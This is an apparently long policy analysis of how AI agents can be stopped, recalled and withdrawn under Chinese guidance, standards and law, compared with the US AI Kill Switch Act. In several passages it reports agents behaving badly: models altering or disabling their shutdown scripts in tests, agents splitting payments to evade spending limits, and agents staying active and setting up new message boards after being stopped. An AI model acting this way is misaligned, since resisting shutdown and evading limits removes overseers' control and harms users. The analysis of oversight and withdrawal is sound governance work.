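Zhu counts recovery as a last line of defence against accidental loss. Recovery can't help when an action is irreversible, so a person has to step in before it happens. The Xinhua and CAICT guide accordingly requires human review of high-risk operations at the execution stage. People who can "always" interrupt an agent can prevent its next action, but they may be too late to stop the one they have just noticed. In the case China Youth Daily reported, an agent wiped a student's computer, and a stop button was little help once the data were gone.

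Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause damage. It may have moved money out of one account but not yet into another, or cancelled an old insurance policy before buying the new one. The designer should therefore choose safe stopping points in advance and let the agent finish a short, harmless operation before it halts. An emergency stop has to override this, since a faulty agent could otherwise delay stopping indefinitely by reporting that it is still in the middle of an important operation.

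### When stopping one agent does not stop the task

When many agents share a task, a replacement can continue the work of one that has stopped. In the Hugging Face attack, some agents remained active after the coordinators had stopped, and replacing the compromised software store had not prevented the agents from setting up a new message board. An operator who stops a group must also deal with the messages, files and pending assignments it leaves behind.

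One remedy is to stop the whole task by revoking its original authorisation, which Huxiu wants users to be able to do with one click. If every sub-agent's permission depends on that authorisation, and each tool checks that it is still valid before acting, the whole chain loses its permissions at once. For example, if a user cancels a trip that a chain of agents is booking, the payment tool rejects the charge even if no one has told the payment agent to stop.

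The method fails if a tool checks the authorisation only at the start, or if an agent has found access outside the chain, as the agents in July did. It also requires companies to cooperate, because the flight agent and the payment agent may belong to different firms. Zhu Chuanqun, who is responsible for agent security at Ant Group, told the Shanghai forum that the spread of failures along chains of agents and the recognition of identities across companies' systems remain practical problems. Experts there proposed that regulators, who have learnt to manage content and behaviour, should also manage relationships, meaning who delegates to whom and where the data go.

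The signatories of the November convention promise to build a joint mechanism for sharing risk information and handling incidents. On 29 July, TC260 published a draft guide on the security of interactions between agents and took comments until 12 August, according to USITO (2026). The draft addresses providers of agents and providers of tools, who would both have to take part in a coordinated stop.

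### Developer, provider and user

TC260 doesn't list the run-time duties of developers, providers and users in principle 1.3. Chen Liang, dean of the AI law school at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, proposed at the Shanghai forum that responsibility should follow control. He would assign it to whoever sets the system's goals and risk thresholds, trains the model and reviews its output, and to whoever profits from the agent's actions or can prevent the harm. The following table applies Chen's test to a running agent and is not an official list.

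| Party | What it controls | Duties that follow |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and updates | Investigate reported faults, warn providers, correct the model |
| Service provider | Gateway, logs, credentials, stop control | Monitor, block, keep records, restore data, inform users |
| User | The task and the permissions granted | Confirm risky actions, stop the agent, report errors |

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the only party that sees the agent's actions as they happen and can block them. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who is running it, so anyone using the model to provide an agent cannot count on the developer to warn them about problems or fix them. A person who installs OpenClaw at home is both provider and user, and also has to keep the logs and backups.

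TC260's July 2026 guidelines on deploying and using agents require strict permission controls throughout an agent's life, according to MLex's *China issues new guidelines on deployment, use of AI agents* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026) records that TC260 held a public consultation on them from 31 March to 15 April and published them on 1 July.

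Many providers will struggle with these duties. Economic Daily reports that most companies using agents in their industries cannot develop their own defences. Wu Hequan expects security firms to sell them continuous services, including live monitoring and responses to abnormal behaviour. Such a firm would need access to the logs and perhaps to the stop control. The contract would have to specify who may stop the agent outside working hours and who pays for a false alarm.

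### Response times, logs and reports

TC260 asks for a "rapid response" in principle 1.2, but its principles and risk chapter set no response time, log-retention period or deadline for reporting incidents. The agencies set none of these in the Opinions' provisions on technology and security either, although they mention "information reporting" as a way to govern lower-risk agents. The five-minute delay mentioned in Huxiu is a commentator's example.

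Companies may still face deadlines under China's general cybersecurity and data laws, which also apply to agents. More detailed technical requirements may come from the Cybersecurity Association of China, which has approved work on a standard for agent security at run time. A vice-president of Ant Group presented the project at the Shanghai forum and said the standard would cover the whole period of operation, with several layers of protection to identify and deal with risks promptly.

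Providers should keep logs long enough for errors to surface. A traveller may not discover a wrong date until they reach the airport, weeks after the booking, and a provider that deletes logs after seven days would no longer have the record. But a complete log also contains identity numbers, private messages and passwords, so the longer it is kept, the more harm a leak could do. A provider could keep the list of actions for longer than the personal contents, though an investigator might then be unable to find a planted instruction that caused the error.

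Reporting deadlines matter most to people outside the company. OpenAI told the Australian authorities about a June intrusion in September. Until then, the portal's owner had no notice from OpenAI that would have prompted it to change passwords, check which files the agent had opened or look for other intruders using the same route.

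## Withdrawing a dangerous agent

After interrupting an agent, its operator must decide whether to let it run again. Stopping a single action, such as a payment, leaves the agent and its accounts in place, and the next instruction can restart it with the same fault. Withdrawal takes the agent out of service. A provider may suspend it until the fault is repaired, recall a version that customers already have, or retire it permanently.

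If a flight-booking agent tries to pay twice for one ticket, a circuit breaker can block the second payment and the user can carry on. But if the agent's latest update makes it do this to one customer in a hundred, blocking individual payments is no longer enough, and the provider should withdraw the update.

### Triggers and decisions in the Chinese texts

Chinese sources use several words for the end of an agent's service. In Huxiu's account of Framework 3.0, the life cycle ends with "deactivation", while CNR lists "exit" as the last step at which companies must build in safety. AIIA's guide to OpenClaw-type agents covers "taking offline". A deactivated agent might return to service, whereas "exit" suggests that the product leaves the market. It is not clear from any of the three words who may force a company to act.

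Under point 11 of the May 2026 Opinions, as translated by Geopolitechs, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators can impose "product recalls" on agents in sensitive sectors and key industries, in line with existing laws and security standards. For an agent that approves loans, the cyberspace authorities would therefore decide together with a financial regulator.

Framework 3.0 sets no threshold for a recall, such as a number of injuries, an amount of financial loss or a failure rate. It also doesn't specify who must carry one out. The provider is the obvious choice because it controls the running software and the credentials, but an agent may combine one company's model, another's application and a third's phone, and each company could argue that another was at fault.

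Geopolitechs expects much stricter rules on recall and liability for agents in medical diagnosis, government approvals, courts and public security than for general office assistants. The agencies mention no recalls for everyday fields. Under the Opinions alone, a booking agent that leaked identity numbers could stay on sale until its provider or an app platform removed it. In point 14 the agencies also propose credit ratings that would count against companies that conceal defects. But the scheme is voluntary, and a company that is hiding defects has little reason to join.

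TC260's five principles include no rule on withdrawing an agent. Principle 1.1 comes closest by calling for prompt action against dangers to the public, but that could cover almost any serious fault. A provider with one confirmed leak and ten suspected ones could not tell from it whether to suspend the agent immediately or keep investigating.

### The American proposal

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, is more precise about both the trigger and the decision. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face break-in became public. 虎嗅网's *AI Kill Switch 法案* (2026), another Huxiu commentary, describes the bill's terms, partly from press reports of the draft.

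| | May 2026 Opinions, point 11 | AI Kill Switch Act, as described by 虎嗅网 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Agents in sensitive sectors and key industries | The most powerful AI systems |
| Who may order a withdrawal | Cyberspace authorities with the relevant regulators | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Trigger | None stated | At least 10 deaths, losses above $100 million, or an AI system that tries to hide or evade its shutdown mechanism |
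| Measures | Recall, alongside filing and testing | Slower operation, suspended access or complete shutdown |
| Status | Policy document of 8 May 2026 | Bill introduced on 23 July 2026 |

The bill would also require incident reports and the preservation of forensic records. A company that disobeyed an emergency order would face a daily fine. The commentary gives the maximum as $20 million in its main text but $2 million in its summary.

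Two of the American triggers depend on damage that has already happened. 虎嗅网 objects that a switch used after ten deaths responds to a disaster rather than preventing one. Acting on the first odd sign is also risky, since a mistaken shutdown could interrupt a hospital or a bank. The trigger for evading shutdown comes earlier because it requires no deaths or losses. It also closely matches the behaviour in Box 1 of Framework 3.0, where models altered or disabled the script meant to stop them.

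The commentary treats every party that could hold the power to shut down an agent with equal caution. A company may delay because a shutdown would lose it money and damage its reputation. A government may use the power for commercial or geopolitical ends. A second AI system may share the blind spots of the one it supervises. The Chinese arrangement involves regulators who know the sector and can judge, for example, what would happen if a hospital lost its agent overnight. Because the arrangement has no stated trigger, regulators can also act early, but companies cannot predict when they will do so and would find a recall hard to contest.

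### Credentials, memory and dependent services

Whoever orders a withdrawal, somebody has to remove the access the agent leaves behind. NHIMG, an industry group concerned with software identities, advises the organisation to revoke the agent's access, retire its credentials and confirm that connected systems no longer accept it (*What should organisations do when an AI agent is no longer needed?*). Otherwise the agent keeps its authority after the task ends, and nobody in the business is responsible for it any longer.

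The operator should first cancel the agent's credentials with the airline, bank or cloud company that issued them. Deleting a password from the agent's files is not enough, because anyone who has copied it can still use the account. The operator should then test whether the old credentials still work.

RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* explains that a language model doesn't keep track of past conversations on its own. Developers add a memory module, often a vector database, which lets software find stored text by its meaning. Deleting the model therefore leaves the traveller's identity number and past trips in the database, so memory needs separate treatment. RAND recommends disabling, encrypting or purging stored memory once nobody needs it.

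TC260 warns in clause 2.1.3(e) that sensitive information from training data can remain hidden in a model's parameters and leak if the model has not "forgotten" it. If a provider has trained the model on its customers' conversations, deleting them from the database will not remove what the model has learnt, so the provider would have to retrain the model or retire it along with the agent.

An immediate purge can destroy evidence, because a false entry in the agent's memory may be the only trace of how an attacker got in. The operator should first freeze the memory and logs, copy them to a store that the agent cannot reach, and then purge the originals. The copy needs its own deletion date because it is a second collection of identity numbers.

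Other services may depend on the agent, such as a company's expenses system that requests receipts from it. The provider needs a list of these services before anything goes wrong, and each service needs a substitute for the agent, which could simply be a person who can be reached by telephone. The Australian Government's *Decommission*, an addendum on agents to its technical standard for AI, also requires Australian agencies to securely decommission or repurpose all computing resources dedicated to the system, including shared components.

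The Chinese agencies' Opinions are less thorough on withdrawal. Point 9 calls for security standards covering an agent's "full lifecycle", but it lists only development, deployment, application and maintenance, not retirement. TC260 filled part of this gap in July with its practice guidance, which includes decommissioning.

### An agent that its provider hosts

Suppose a company runs a flight-booking agent on its own servers. At ten in the morning it learns that the latest version sends identity numbers to the wrong sellers. The agent is working on 2,000 bookings and has already sent an order to an airline or a payment company for 300 of them. The company could proceed as follows.

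1. **Close the agent.** The company blocks new requests and ends all 2,000 tasks. Customers don't have to install or delete anything.
2. **Stop the orders already sent.** 虎嗅网 points out that halting a model and barring access to it do not call back its earlier commands. The company has to ask the airlines and payment companies to hold the 300 orders. Some will already have gone through, and those customers may need refunds.
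3. **Cancel the credentials.** This includes any that the agent passed to sub-agents. The company then checks that a trial payment fails.
4. **Save the evidence and clear the memory.** Investigators receive a copy of the records, and the company purges the agent's own store.
5. **Inform the people affected.** Customers learn which bookings are unfinished and whether a stranger has their identity number. Services that depend on the agent switch to their substitutes.
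6. **Repair or retire.** If the previous version was sound, the company can restore it with new credentials. If nobody can find the cause, the agent stays off, and the company wipes or reuses the machines.

The company decides for itself whether to withdraw the agent, because travel is unlikely to count as a sensitive sector. It loses bookings every hour the agent is offline, so it will be tempted to wait for more evidence. It could reduce that temptation by setting a trigger in advance, such as one confirmed leak of an identity number, and by letting an engineer on duty withdraw the agent without asking the sales department.

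Withdrawing a dangerous agent relies on the company having the only copy of the model. In clause 2.1.4(a), TC260 warns that flaws in computing infrastructure can let attackers steal a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves. The company could still close its own service after such a theft, but the thief's copy would keep working.

### An agent built on downloaded weights

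Open-weight developers deliberately give away copies of their models. In discussing safety mechanisms, TC260 concedes in clause 2.1.1(b) that nobody can repair every copy of an open-source model. The concession does not mention withdrawal, but a developer that can't deliver a repair to every copy can't recall every copy either.

This matters particularly in China, where several leading developers publish their models' weights. The Straits Times reports that these developers promote open models partly because security teams can inspect, modify and deploy them for defence. Experts it quotes warn that others can modify and redistribute the models with little oversight.

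Suppose a developer has published a model's weights, and 10,000 companies and individuals have built booking agents on it. Researchers then discover that the model splits payments to get round spending limits and disables the script meant to shut it down. The developer can remove the weights from its download page. This stops new downloads there but doesn't affect the 10,000 agents, copies on other websites, or models that people have made by training this one further.

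The developer can also publish a corrected version and a warning. If nine in ten operators install the correction within a month, 1,000 faulty agents remain. Some of the remaining operators never saw the warning. Others removed the safeguards deliberately and like the model as it is, so the most dangerous copies are the least likely to be replaced.

Companies that run the model openly are easier to reach. A regulator can locate a hospital or bank and could order it to withdraw its agent under point 11 of the Opinions. The hospital would then follow the same steps as the hosting company, but could not rely on the developer for help. Cloud companies are another point of control. AIIA reports that leading Chinese AI companies and cloud providers offer ready-made installations and hosted versions of OpenClaw-type agents. A cloud company could remove a faulty installation from its catalogue and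 warn customers who had used it.

When nobody can recall an agent's weights, the best hope is to limit what the agent can do. Huxiu expects no central off switch for agents, but every platform, bank or other company whose permission an agent needs can refuse it. For example, if the bank refuses its payments, a faulty booking agent on a home computer can still compare flights but can't buy a ticket.

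Such refusals work only if the bank recognises the agent, which is difficult if the agent logs in with its owner's password and behaves like a person. They also don't stop an agent that someone has set to break into computers, since it doesn't need anybody's consent. Its operator can keep it running indefinitely with a copy of the weights and enough computing power, possibly without the developer or a regulator knowing that it exists.

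The permanence of open weights also has advantages. A hospital with its own copy doesn't lose its agent if the developer goes bankrupt or suspends its service. In clause 2.1.4(c), TC260 lists foreign governments cutting off chips, software, tools and services as a separate security risk. For a Chinese user, an American official's power to shut down a hosted model could be such a risk, which the user can avoid by downloading a model.

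The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to shut them down completely. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot shut down other people's copies. Read literally, the requirement would therefore prevent American companies from publishing their strongest models.

### Red lines and removed knowledge

Nobody can reliably withdraw an open model, so precautions have to come before an accident. One is to restrict what people may do with the weights. In the CCTV interview *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, the interviewer told Wen Yuheng that Framework 3.0 names prohibited acts and sets red lines for downloading and using open models, but neither of them listed the red lines.

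Red lines could work reasonably well for organisations that want to stay on good terms with regulators, but they reduce careless use more than malicious use. If one forbade removing a model's safeguards, for instance, a cloud company would have grounds to refuse a customer who did so, and a university could add the ban to its rules. A criminal would ignore the ban, and a user in another country might never hear of it. It would also be hard to enforce, because someone can modify a model on a private machine without leaving any sign an inspector could see.

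Developers could also remove dangerous knowledge before they publish, for example by taking material on cyberattacks out of the training data.

Removing hacking material from a model's training data has an advantage over a safeguard, because a user can't unlock knowledge that the model never acquired. But the effect may be modest. If a developer's last model scored 30 per cent on a hacking test, and its next model would score 90 per cent with the material and 80 per cent without it, removing the material would prevent only a sixth of the increase. General skill in programming and planning also helps with hacking, and a developer could not remove that without making the product worse. People who have the weights can also train the model on the missing material, which is not secret.

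Removing the material also makes a model less useful to security teams, who need to understand attacks to stop them. Removal does not address the behaviour in clause 2.1.1(d), because a model that knows less about hacking may be just as inclined to split a payment or alter a shutdown script. A developer would need to test for these tendencies separately, since hacking tests measure only capability.

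A developer could also offer a model only as a hosted service at first and publish the weights later. Until then, it could still withdraw the model centrally. Outside testers could examine the model during this trial period, and any finding on an agreed list, such as an attempt to disable a shutdown script, would stop publication. Two weeks would be a short trial, because OpenAI's agents used unsanctioned message boards for about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A longer trial would catch more faults, but a developer that waited three months might lose users to competitors that published at once.

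## Legal force and China's other rules on agents

Framework 3.0 is guidance, so a company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring it. Only a legal duty, which the framework can't impose, could make every developer test an open model for the same length of time before publishing it. Developers' legal duties in China come mostly from general laws on networks, personal data and generative AI. The controls designed for agents are still largely recommendations, although officials have started work on one set of mandatory requirements.

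### A yardstick for regulators

TC260 writes in the framework's preface that it wants to build a practical consensus on preventing and managing AI risks. Wen Yuheng gave the framework somewhat more weight in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, calling it a ruler that regulators can use to measure a company and saying that companies should first follow the framework themselves.

The framework is most useful where a binding law is vague. Suppose a flight-booking agent leaks identity numbers. China's data law requires a company to take necessary measures to protect them, but it doesn't specify which measures are necessary for an agent. An inspector could point to clause 2.2.1, where TC260 lists excessive permissions as a risk, and ask why the agent could read every document on the phone. The framework would help the inspector show that the company had been careless, but any fine would be based on the data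 law. Two inspectors could still apply the framework and disagree, because TC260's principles and risk clauses don't define what counts as compliance.

TC260's guidance has gained practical force before. In early 2024 the committee published a non-binding technical document on basic security requirements for generative AI services. Providers of public chatbots already had to pass a security assessment before filing their services with the authorities, and the document set out what to assess. In practice, it became the checklist for entering the market, and a year later it became a recommended national standard. Framework 3.0 is much broader and would work poorly as a checklist, so it will more likely influence companies through the standards that TC260 and other bodies derive from it.

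### The May 2026 Opinions and the date of 15 July

The May 2026 Opinions are not binding rules, and 15 July 2026 is not the date they become enforceable, contrary to some trade notes and machine-assisted summaries.

The Opinions are a policy document. Xinhua's official English report, *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls them "implementation guidelines", and Reuters called them joint guidelines. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official describes them as a concrete measure for carrying out the State Council's "AI+" policy, which aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of agents, new smart devices and similar applications by 2027.

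The wording also fits a policy document. In the machine translation published by the newsletter Sinocism, the typical verbs in the opening points are "strengthen", "support" and "develop". In Geopolitechs' translation of point 5, the agencies call for faster research into policies and regulations on agents, which would be odd if they thought they were already issuing the regulations. Their provisions on technology and security include no fines and no date of entry into force.

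The agencies could not have created fines through a policy opinion, because under China's Administrative Penalty Law only laws, regulations and formal government rules can establish administrative penalties. Officials will still draft later rules with the Opinions in mind. A company that disregards them risks a tougher rule later, or an inspection under a law that already applies.

The date belongs to the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services, which cover AI companions and similar products. Southern Metropolis Daily's *元宝、豆包、千问下线智能体功能* (2026) reports that five agencies published these measures on 10 April, to take effect on 15 July. The measures are easy to confuse with the Opinions because the three agencies behind the Opinions were among the five, and because the companies behind two of China's best-known chatbots announced that they would close their "agent" features on the same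 day. Those features were mostly user-made characters and assistants, and only some carried out tasks.

### The law that already binds developers

Several laws and rules written mostly with other products in mind apply to AI agents. The table lists the duties most likely to affect an agent's developer or provider.

| Law or rule | Main duties | Penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, amended from January 2026 | Keep network logs for at least six months; prepare for incidents; repair security defects and inform users and the authorities | Fines of up to 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |
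| Personal Information Protection Law, 2021 | Collect only necessary data; obtain separate consent for sensitive data | Up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover |
| Interim measures on generative AI services, 2023 | Use lawful training data; stop illegal output; assess and file services that can sway public opinion | Penalties under other laws; otherwise a warning or an order to correct, and suspension in serious cases |
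| Trial measures on science and technology ethics review, 2023 | Review risky research; obtain a second expert review for certain highly autonomous decision systems | Penalties under other laws and rules |
| Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI services, 2026 | Assess the service; file its algorithm; protect minors; avoid emotional manipulation | Legal liability for providers; suspension or removal from app stores |

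The Cybersecurity Law fills some of the gaps in the guidance on monitoring. It requires network logs to be kept for at least six months, which should cover most errors that surface weeks after a booking. However, network logs record a system's operation and security events, and they may not include everything an agent read and planned before it chose the flight.

Under CAC rules in force since November 2025, ordinary network operators must also report relatively serious incidents within four hours, and critical infrastructure operators within one hour. These deadlines apply only when the damage is large enough, so an agent that sent ten identity numbers to strangers would probably not trigger them.

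The largest fines in the table concern personal data. A booking agent handles bank details and a record of the traveller's movements, both of which count as sensitive. Its provider could face a serious penalty if the agent leaks them. But if the agent splits a payment to get round the user's limit of 5,000 yuan, that alone does not break any rule in the table, and the customer might have to claim the money back under contract or consumer law.

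The 2023 measures on generative AI were designed for chatbots, so they regulate the content that a service produces for the public in China. They usually cover an agent with a chat window, but their duties mainly concern what it writes, not what it buys or deletes. They also exempt systems that a company uses only internally, including many of the agents employees build for themselves.

The ethics rules apply earlier, during research. They require a second expert review for highly autonomous decision systems in settings that pose safety or health risks. A hospital agent that decides on treatment could need this review, but a booking agent almost certainly would not.

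### Companions, work assistants and the July withdrawals

The anthropomorphic measures are the most recent binding rules in the group, and the only ones whose obvious targets include "agent" products. They cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and communication style, and that offer the public ongoing emotional interaction.

Southern Metropolis Daily lists three situations in which a provider must carry out a security assessment and submit the report to the provincial cyberspace authority:

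- It launches such a service or adds such functions to a product.
- New technology causes a major change in the service.
- The service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

The framework's principles lack exact triggers like these. App stores must check that a provider has completed the assessment and filing, and must refuse, warn, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. These checks can cover small developers that inspectors may never visit, because such developers can hardly reach phone users without an app store.

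Economic Information Daily's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) lists the forbidden conduct, including tricking users into giving up personal information and manipulating their feelings to push them into unreasonable decisions. According to Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), providers must also recognise situations such as extreme distress or a large financial loss, calm the user and intervene if necessary. This binding duty to interrupt applies to conversations rather than to actions such as payments.

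The measures exempt most task agents, including customer service, work assistants, and education and research tools, provided they don't involve continuing emotional interaction. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told Science and Technology Daily that regulators should distinguish more clearly between task agents and companions. A booking agent that remembers a lonely customer's birthday and chats with them every evening could become subject to the measures even if its access to money stayed the same.

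Companies reacted without being punished first. Tencent's Yuanbao removed its agent feature on 30 June, and ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that theirs would close on 15 July. *告别“赛博恋人”？* (Beijing News, 2026) reports that recommended agents still opened in both apps that afternoon, although Doubao no longer let users create new ones. By the evening Doubao's agent tab had gone. ByteDance kept part of the business by directing users who wanted companions to a separate app, Maoxiang.

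In National Business Daily's *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (2026), Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, blamed the withdrawals on high compliance costs and uncertainty about the rules. Xue said that people understand "emotion" differently, and that some companies would rather suspend a service than guess where the boundary lies. Southern Metropolis Daily noted that the three apps had also offered tool-type agents. Neither Qwen nor Yuanbao had answered by publication whether those agents would return. The rule therefore seems to have led companies to withdraw some products that it expressly exempts.

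Part of the burden fell on users. Qwen told its users to copy or export their agents' settings and important conversations before the closure, because they would lose access to both afterwards. Doubao gave its users until 15 October before it began processing the stored data under its privacy policy. Both companies planned these withdrawals weeks ahead, but users would get no such warning if a dangerous agent were withdrawn in an emergency.

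### From guidance to mandatory standards

The framework's controls are most likely to become binding through standards. In the codes for Chinese national standards, GB marks a mandatory standard, GB/T a recommended one, and GB/Z a guidance document. Industry associations issue group standards, which are voluntary unless a contract or a regulator adopts them.

| Document | Responsible body | Status | Force |
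|---|---|---|---|
| Security requirements for agents' actions | China Software Industry Association | In effect since October 2025 | Voluntary |
| Agent interconnection series, GB/Z 185—2026 | National standards authorities | Published by early July 2026 | Guidance |
| Guidelines on deploying and using agents | TC260 | Published 1 July 2026 | Guidance |
| Security of interactions between agents | TC260 | Draft; comments closed in August 2026 | Guidance |
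| Basic security requirements for agent applications | CAC | Project approved in July 2026 | Mandatory once in force |

The last of these matters most because it would be legally binding. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), a report by the industry newspaper People's Posts and Telecommunications News, says the Standardization Administration has approved a plan for a mandatory standard on agents offered to the public. The drafters are to turn general red lines into requirements that laboratories can test, and the standard is to give regulators a legal basis for supervision and market access. China's Standardization Law forbids companies to sell products or provide services that fail a mandatory standard.

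The newspaper lists four threats behind the project: leaked information, uncontrolled permissions, misused tools and departures from the user's intention. All four closely resemble agent risks in clause 2.2.1 of Framework 3.0. The two projects also share people and institutions. The three lead drafters of the standard include CNCERT, which also worked on version 2.0 of the framework, and China Mobile. Some metrics from China Mobile's benchmark proposal could well end up in the standard, in which case a company that sells agents would have helped write the criteria for judging its own products.

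The standard covers products and services for the public, so it appears to exclude agents that a factory or bank builds only for its own staff. A standard with this scope might not have covered the coding agent that PocketOS used internally.

The interconnection series covers how agents identify themselves, describe their abilities, find one another and call tools. In Yicai's *智能体互联网从概念走向落地* (2026), Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute said the series set an entry threshold for agents' capabilities. As a GB/Z document, it can't keep anyone out of the market, but other companies' systems may reject an agent that doesn't follow it.

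TC260's July guidelines give non-binding advice on how to meet binding statutes. They too are easy to misread as law, and Digital Policy Alert files them under "cybersecurity regulation".

More technical rules may follow. DoNews' *AI智能体标准立项* (2026), a repost from the business-data company Tianyancha, reports that the industry ministry has consulted on plans for standards on agent interfaces and on the security of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). These standards are still proposals, so they are not yet requirements for developers.

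### Filing reviews, sector rules and procurement

In December, Zhao Jingwu described a new five-year informatisation plan from the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. The plan calls for better assessment and filing of agents, on-device large models and anthropomorphic services. It also calls for a system of security risk assessments for applications in key fields. A filing review would let officials examine an agent before its release. If the reviewers borrow from Framework 3.0 as they once borrowed from TC260's requirements for chatbots, the framework's advice on permissions and testing could become a condition for filing.

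Points 3 and 11 of the Opinions do not create duties by themselves. Under point 3, the three agencies support drafting mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security. The filing, testing and recalls in point 11 depend on other laws, regulations and standards.

The duties now in force in these fields come from older sector law. Software that diagnoses disease can count as a medical device, which must be registered before sale and can be recalled. Car makers must recall vehicles with dangerous defects, including faulty software. The device rules would normally not cover a hospital agent that only schedules appointments, even if it can read every patient's file. Yicai reports that the authorities are coordinating 146 projects for national AI standards, including safety standards for finance, education, health care and emergency management. These standards may narrow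 some of the gaps.

Procurement is currently a weaker route. *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the CAC's guide to using AI models in government. The CAC urges lower-level governments to use the same systems as the offices above them, so if a ministry insisted on an independent stop control for its agents, the requirement could spread to hundreds of local offices. But the guide doesn't specify how to choose a model, and it gives the ministry no reason to insist on such a control.

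China doesn't yet have a general AI law, which would settle more of these questions. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to the policy briefing *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. It also mentioned laws on shared elements, such as data, computing power and algorithms, and on important uses. In August, Sun Xiaobo, a senior Foreign Ministry official, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research into broader legislation, The Straits Times reports. His reference to "research" suggests that a finished bill was not close.

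### The force behind each control

The next table lists the advice on the four main controls alongside the closest binding duties. Where a duty covers only certain services, only the advice applies to other agents.

| Control | Documents that advise it | Nearest binding duty |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Framework 3.0, clause 2.2.1 (as a risk); Opinions, points 6 and 8; TC260's July guidelines | Personal Information Protection Law, for access to personal data |
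| Testing | Framework 3.0, according to CNR; Opinions, points 8, 11 and 12 | Assessments under the generative AI and anthropomorphic measures, for the services they cover |
| Interruption | Framework 3.0, principle 1.5; Opinions, points 2, 6 and 10 | Cybersecurity Law, for security incidents |
| Withdrawal | Opinions, point 11; TC260's July guidelines | Cybersecurity Law, for repairing security defects; sector law, for recalling medical devices and vehicles |

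The binding duties tend to address harm to data, networks or public opinion, so they suit an agent that leaks an identity number better than one that books the wrong flight or disables its own shutdown script in a test. A regulator would probably have no grounds for a fine if a model altered such a script without affecting anyone outside the laboratory, although TC260 treats this behaviour as a serious warning sign.

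Enforcement will also be hard to count. Nobody can be fined under Framework 3.0 itself, so a penalty for a badly controlled agent would appear as a data or cybersecurity case. The authorities have already used a different power against one agent developer, Manus. The same policy briefing reports that shortly before the Opinions appeared, China's foreign investment review office blocked a foreign takeover of the company and ordered the parties to undo the deal. The case concerned Manus's ownership rather than the safety of its agents, but it shows that Beijing acts forcefully when it has a binding instrument and a strong interest.

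The November convention, the companies' most visible collective response since September, is voluntary, and outsiders can judge its promises only by what the companies do next.

### Can soft guidance keep up?

Supporters of the Chinese approach see its speed as the main advantage. Wen described three versions in three years as progress in small, quick steps. Li Yangchun, whose academy helped draft the framework, told CNR that governance should run alongside the technology and improve with it. TC260 published its examples of models escaping from tests less than two months after Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, faster than any legislature could have passed a considered law.

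Zhao Jingwu reasons that detailed duties should wait because the technology, business models and division of labour behind agents are still unsettled. A duty that suits today's design may not suit next year's. The generative AI measures support this point, because the most pressing risk shifted from what models write to what agents do within three years. The July withdrawals also support waiting, since a binding rule with a vague boundary led companies to shut down harmless tools along with the companions.

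On the opposite reading, guidance without duties, thresholds or visible enforcement changes little. Controls cost money and make an agent slower or less convenient, so a company that adopts them takes on a burden that a careless competitor avoids. The Opinions proposed tiers of governance in May, but in July Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, was still asking for graded management of high-risk agents and clear responsibilities for those who develop, deploy and run them, according to Economic Daily. Huxiu similarly describes accountability as the least mature part of China's system for agents, behind identity and authorisation.

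The companies' behaviour supports this second reading. Three of China's largest technology companies changed popular products to comply with a binding measure that had a fixed date, whereas the guidance on agents has so far produced mainly standards projects and promises. The comparison isn't perfect, because closing a chat feature is easier than rebuilding an agent's permissions, and some companies may have tightened their controls without announcing it.

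Both readings can be right about different stages. Guidance can describe new risks quickly and test controls before they become compulsory, but it is a poor way to make a reluctant company adopt them. The success of the approach depends on how soon the useful parts become binding, and the mandatory standard is the best test of that. Chinese rules normally allow up to 24 months from the approval of such a project to the submission of the finished text. If the drafters use all of that time, the standard will not be ready for approval until July 2028, after the State Council's 2027 deadline for widespread use of agents and similar products.
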